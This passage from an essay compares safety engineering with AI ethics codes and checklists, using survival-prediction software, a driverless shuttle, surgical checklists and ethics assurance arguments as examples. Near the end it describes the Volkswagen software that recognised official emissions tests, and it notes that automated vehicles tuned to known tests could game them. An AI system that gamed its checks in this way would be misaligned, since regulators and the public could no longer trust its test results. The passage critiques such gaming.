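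The contrast is less sharp than it appears in the table. American car makers also judge their own compliance before sale. An organisation can state an ethical aim as precisely as a braking distance, for example by requiring a sepsis alert to catch at least 75% of cases in every ethnic group. The two columns differ more in how the items are written than in whether their subject is safety or ethics.

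### Rewriting "Is there human oversight?"

Uber could truthfully have answered yes to this question on the night of the Tempe crash, because an operator was in the driver's seat.

Medical software can pass an ethics checklist just as easily. García-Gómez and colleagues describe a system that predicts one-year survival and quality of life for hospital patients over 65, to help doctors decide whom to include in palliative care. They define one of their proposed safeguards, "clinicians double-check", as a confirmation that the user gives before sending a case to the system, agreeing to use it with its limitations. Although the name suggests that a doctor checks the prediction, there is no prediction to check at that point, so the safeguard is closer to accepting terms and conditions.

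Here is the same question rewritten for that system and for the shuttle. The figures are invented, and doctors and operators would have to help set the real ones.

| | Survival prediction | Driverless shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A doctor relies on a wrong prediction, and a patient who could have recovered misses treatment | The shuttle drives on while a passenger is in danger, for example from smoke |
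| Requirement | The software shall hide its prediction until the doctor has recorded an estimate. If the two differ by more than 20 percentage points, a second doctor shall see the patient before anyone changes the treatment | When a passenger presses the stop button at 60 km/h, the shuttle shall stop within 9 seconds, unless it must first clear a level crossing. A remote operator shall answer within 30 seconds |
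| If nobody acts | The current treatment continues | The shuttle stays where it is, unlocks its doors when that is safe and calls the emergency services |
| Evidence | Twice a year, doctors review 50 old cases with wrong predictions and reject at least 35 | Track tests of the button, and test calls during the busiest hour |
| Result of failure | The hospital switches the predictions off until the doctors pass | The operator runs fewer shuttles until it has enough staff |

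The 9 seconds cover one second to respond, about seven to brake at 2.4 m/s² (the comfort limit for standing passengers), and a small margin. The doctors' test uses the same pass mark as the sepsis alert's silent test, 35 out of 50. A group that catches only 60% of wrong predictions would rarely reach it.

EU law already contains part of the shuttle's requirement. The European Commission requires driverless vehicles to give passengers a way to request a stop and, if the design relies on a remote operator, a way to call the operator, but it sets no time limit for either. Its 2026 rules for automated valet parking also require a test of the stop control, in which the tester has to override the system from outside the vehicle while the car is driving itself.

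A rewritten requirement also lets the hospital estimate how much staff time it needs. If the hospital uses the predictions for 200 patients a month and 15% of them need the second doctor, that adds 30 consultations, or ten hours at 20 minutes each. A manager who decides the hospital can't spare that time has learned that it may be unable to use the system safely, which a "yes" on a form would not have shown.

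### Whether codes and checklists change decisions

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) intends its code of ethics to serve as a basis for ethical decisions. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested the code's effect on 63 students and 105 professional developers, who resolved 11 short dilemmas as the new lead developer of an imaginary company. About half were told that the ACM code was the backbone of the company's culture and saw a short version of it. The others were told only that the company had strong ethical standards. Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference to the answers on any dilemma, for either students or professionals.

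One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software made diesel cars run cleanly only when it detected an official test. According to the published counts, 21 of the 49 professionals given the code of ethics (43%) were willing to write such software, compared with 21 of the 56 without it (38%).

These numbers are too small to show that the code had no effect. The 95% margin of error on the difference is about 19 percentage points, so the effect could be anywhere from a 13-point drop in the share to a 24-point rise. The choices were also hypothetical, and the comparison group had also heard an appeal to ethics. Earlier studies in other fields had mixed results, though several found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that merely showing developers a code doesn't have a large effect, but it provides little evidence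 about a code that an employer enforces.

Knowing about a real case may influence decisions more. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards had agreed to write the software, compared with 12 of the other 44. McNamara and colleagues did not assign this knowledge at random, so the students who followed the news may simply have been more careful. Still, the result fits the way safety engineers train, by studying particular accidents.

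Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, explains why principles might have so little effect. At least 84 initiatives had published principles for AI by then, and many resembled those of medical ethics. But medicine has four supports that he finds missing in AI development:

- a shared aim, the patient's health, with a legal duty to put it first
- a long professional history, with detailed norms of good conduct
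- proven ways of turning principles into daily practice
- courts, licensing boards and other bodies that can punish negligence

Without them, he argues, each company interprets words such as "fair" as it likes, and a published code may give false assurance. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found the same pattern in their review of ethics guidelines, which converged on five principles, including transparency and fairness, but differed substantially on what these meant and how to apply them. Mittelstadt also cites a meta-analysis of professional codes in general, which found that codes had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour unless organisations built them into their culture and enforced them.

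Parts of his argument apply less now than they did in 2019. For AI in medical devices and vehicles, the last gap has become much smaller, since regulators can refuse approval and injured people can sue. Methods such as AMLAS have begun to fill the third gap, at least for safety. The first gap remains, because a developer's main legal duty is still to its company and shareholders. Most of his criticism still seems right for AI outside regulated products.

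*Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (Madaio et al., 2020) describes work with 48 practitioners to design a fairness checklist that would be useful to the people filling it in. Fairness work in the practitioners' companies often depended on individuals who raised the subject on their own initiative, sometimes at risk to their careers. A checklist could give these individuals formal backing and a set time to raise concerns. The practitioners wanted it to fit their existing workflow and prompt discussion, but worried that colleagues would reduce it to ticking boxes. The study did not test whether the checklist made products fairer.

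### The surgical checklist

In an operating theatre, a checklist can be a real safety tool. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. Haynes and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, compared results before and after its introduction at eight hospitals in eight countries. Urbach and colleagues (2014) repeated the comparison across a whole province in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*:

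| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Operations studied | About 7,700 | About 216,000 |
| Deaths before | 1.5% | 0.71% |
| Deaths after | 0.8% | 0.65% |
| Complications before | 11.0% | 3.86% |
| Complications after | 7.0% | 3.82% |

The fall in deaths in Ontario was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase, which is consistent with a modest benefit but not with a near-halving like the one in the first study.

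Several differences could explain the gap. Ontario's patients were at lower risk, so they had less to gain. Neither study had a control group, so other improvements may have contributed to the first result. How hospitals introduced the checklist probably mattered too. In the first study, local teams taught it through lectures, written material or direct guidance, and the share of patients who received all six tracked safety steps rose from 34% to 57%. Ontario's hospitals had to publish how often they used the checklist, and nearly all reported using it almost every time. Urbach and colleagues accepted that more intensive team training or better monitoring might have produced a larger effect.

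A ticked box can also be weak evidence that a check was done properly. *Compliance and use of the World Health Organization checklist in UK operating theatres* (Pickering et al., 2013) reports on 294 operations observed in five hospitals. Teams attempted the pause before incision in 87% of operations, but shared all the required information in only about half of those pauses. They attempted the final check in 9% of operations.

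Each item on the surgical checklist addresses a known hazard, such as operating on the wrong side or leaving a sponge inside the patient. One item sets a time limit, requiring the team to confirm that the patient received any necessary antibiotic within the last 60 minutes. If the answer to an item is "no", someone can act on it before the surgeon cuts. An AI ethics question that a product manager answers once, months before release, has none of these advantages.

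### What safety requirements leave out

Suppose the survival prediction is accurate and doctors catch nearly all its errors. A hospital short of beds then starts using it to decide which older patients may enter intensive care. The software works as before, but the hospital now uses it to stay within budget, and the patients never agreed to that. The hazard log might not reveal this problem, because the people who compiled it were looking for wrong predictions.

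Safety figures can fail to show unfairness. If the shuttle has no ramp, wheelchair users can't board, so none will be hurt on it. The injury record will look excellent even though those who relied on the old bus have lost their transport. This differs from a risk hidden by averages, because the excluded group doesn't appear in the data at all.

A safeguard that looks sensible may describe an unfairness without correcting it. If the data used to train the survival prediction did not record ethnicity, the "bias check" that García-Gómez and colleagues propose would report this as a limitation. Doctors should know about it, but disclosing it does not help patients whose prognosis the software gets wrong.

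In *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022) object to the habit of treating ethics as an addition to safety. They argue that safety is one part of ethics because avoiding harm is an ethical aim. That seems right, and it means an ethics review should start from the safety case and then address the questions the safety case leaves out.

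### Ethics assurance arguments

Several researchers have tried to structure those questions as a safety case. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) was an early proposal, and *Fair by design* (2024) builds such a case for a single claim, that software supporting clinical decisions is fair. Porter and colleagues attempt a broader case. Its top claim is that using the system will be ethically acceptable, by which they mean that nobody it affects could reasonably reject the decision to deploy it.

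To support that claim, the team lists each affected group and records what the group gains, what risks remain for it and how the system limits its choices. They illustrate the method with an imaginary robotaxi service. For the shuttle, part of the result might be:

| Group | Benefit | Remaining risk | Limit on choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | A cheaper, more frequent service | A fall during hard braking | No driver to ask for help |
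| Pedestrians | Perhaps fewer collisions | Being hit by the shuttle | They cannot opt out |
| Bus drivers | None | Losing their jobs | Little say in the decision |
| Wheelchair users | None without a ramp | Being stranded | They lose the old bus |

The team then checks that no group carries risk without any benefit and that any group that benefits only slightly receives compensation. The last two rows fail, so the operator would have to add a ramp and offer the drivers retraining or other work. Next, the team checks whether the service would entrench existing inequalities. Finally, representatives of all the groups discuss the table and propose changes until each can accept the result without an unpalatable compromise.

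Consent is difficult to get on a public road because nobody can ask every pedestrian before they cross. Porter and colleagues suggest that a trustworthy regulator may consent on people's behalf where asking them is not feasible. Road safety has always worked this way, but it places a heavy burden on the regulator, which needs to hear from pedestrians as well as companies.

The method's main weakness is that it has no test for "reasonably". A taxi driver and a city council may disagree in good faith about whether retraining is fair compensation, and a wealthy company can afford to argue for longer. Porter and colleagues recognise that powerful parties may dominate, and they list how to measure psychological harm and lost privacy as open research questions. They also warn against using their pattern as a checklist. A regulator could not yet refuse approval on the basis of such an argument as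 firmly as it can after a failed braking test. The table is still worth making because the company has to write down who bears the risk and who gets the benefit.

*Ethics in conversation* (2023) applies the same pattern to an AI voice agent in healthcare. *E-LENS* (2025) reverses the pattern by making the ethics argument for an AI model one component of a wider safety argument for the whole system. This may fit existing approval procedures more easily, but the top claim might not clearly cover an injustice that injures nobody.

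A smaller step may be more practical for most companies. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) proposes making the failure to achieve a principle the subject of a risk analysis. "The alert should be fair" then becomes "the alert catches far fewer cases in one ethnic group", which has causes, a threshold and an owner like any other failure. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) adds that ethical and safety claims both need a defined comparator or baseline, which can change the verdict. If the alert's sensitivity differs by 5 percentage points between two groups, it looks unfair by itself, but if nurses working without it show a gap of 12 points, it makes care fairer.

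### An ethical rule in vehicle law

Some technical regulations already include ethical principles. The European Commission forbids driverless vehicles from weighing people by their personal characteristics when the vehicle cannot avoid endangering someone's life. For example, a car may not hit an older person instead of a younger one because of their ages. A manufacturer that breaks this rule can be refused approval. The amendment of March 2026 left the rule unchanged.

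An authority could test whether a car treats people equally regardless of age by running the same simulated emergency twice, once with a young adult in the road and once with an old one, and checking that the car makes the same choice. This would catch a deliberate preference but could miss an accidental one. A detector that overlooks children more often than adults gives children less protection, even if the car isn't programmed to consider age. A maker that takes equal treatment seriously would therefore also set a maximum miss rate for each age group.

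The rule's scope is also partly unclear. The same regulation requires manufacturers to take the vulnerability of road users into account, which clearly allows a car to be more careful around a cyclist than around a lorry. A child is also more fragile than an adult, but the text does not specify whether that counts as vulnerability or as a personal characteristic.

### When safety work becomes box-ticking

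Safety engineers have no reason to feel superior about checklists, since the people who wrote the Nimrod's safety case treated it as paperwork too.

A measurable requirement, unlike a vague question, can also fail because a product is designed around the test. Volkswagen faced numerical emissions limits, official tests and heavy penalties, but its engineers wrote software to recognise the test. McNamara and colleagues cite an estimate of 59 early deaths in the United States from the additional pollution. A maker of driverless vehicles that tunes its software to known tests can get a similar result without intending to cheat, so authorities should vary the tests and compare the results with data from vehicles in service.

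A check that never stops anything is a warning sign. Suppose that doctors who examine the survival predictions would reject about 5% of them. The chance of seeing no rejections in 200 cases would be 0.95²⁰⁰, or less than 1 in 25,000. If the hospital's doctors have approved 200 predictions in a row, they are almost certainly approving them without examining them, and the hospital should treat its human oversight as absent until it finds out why.
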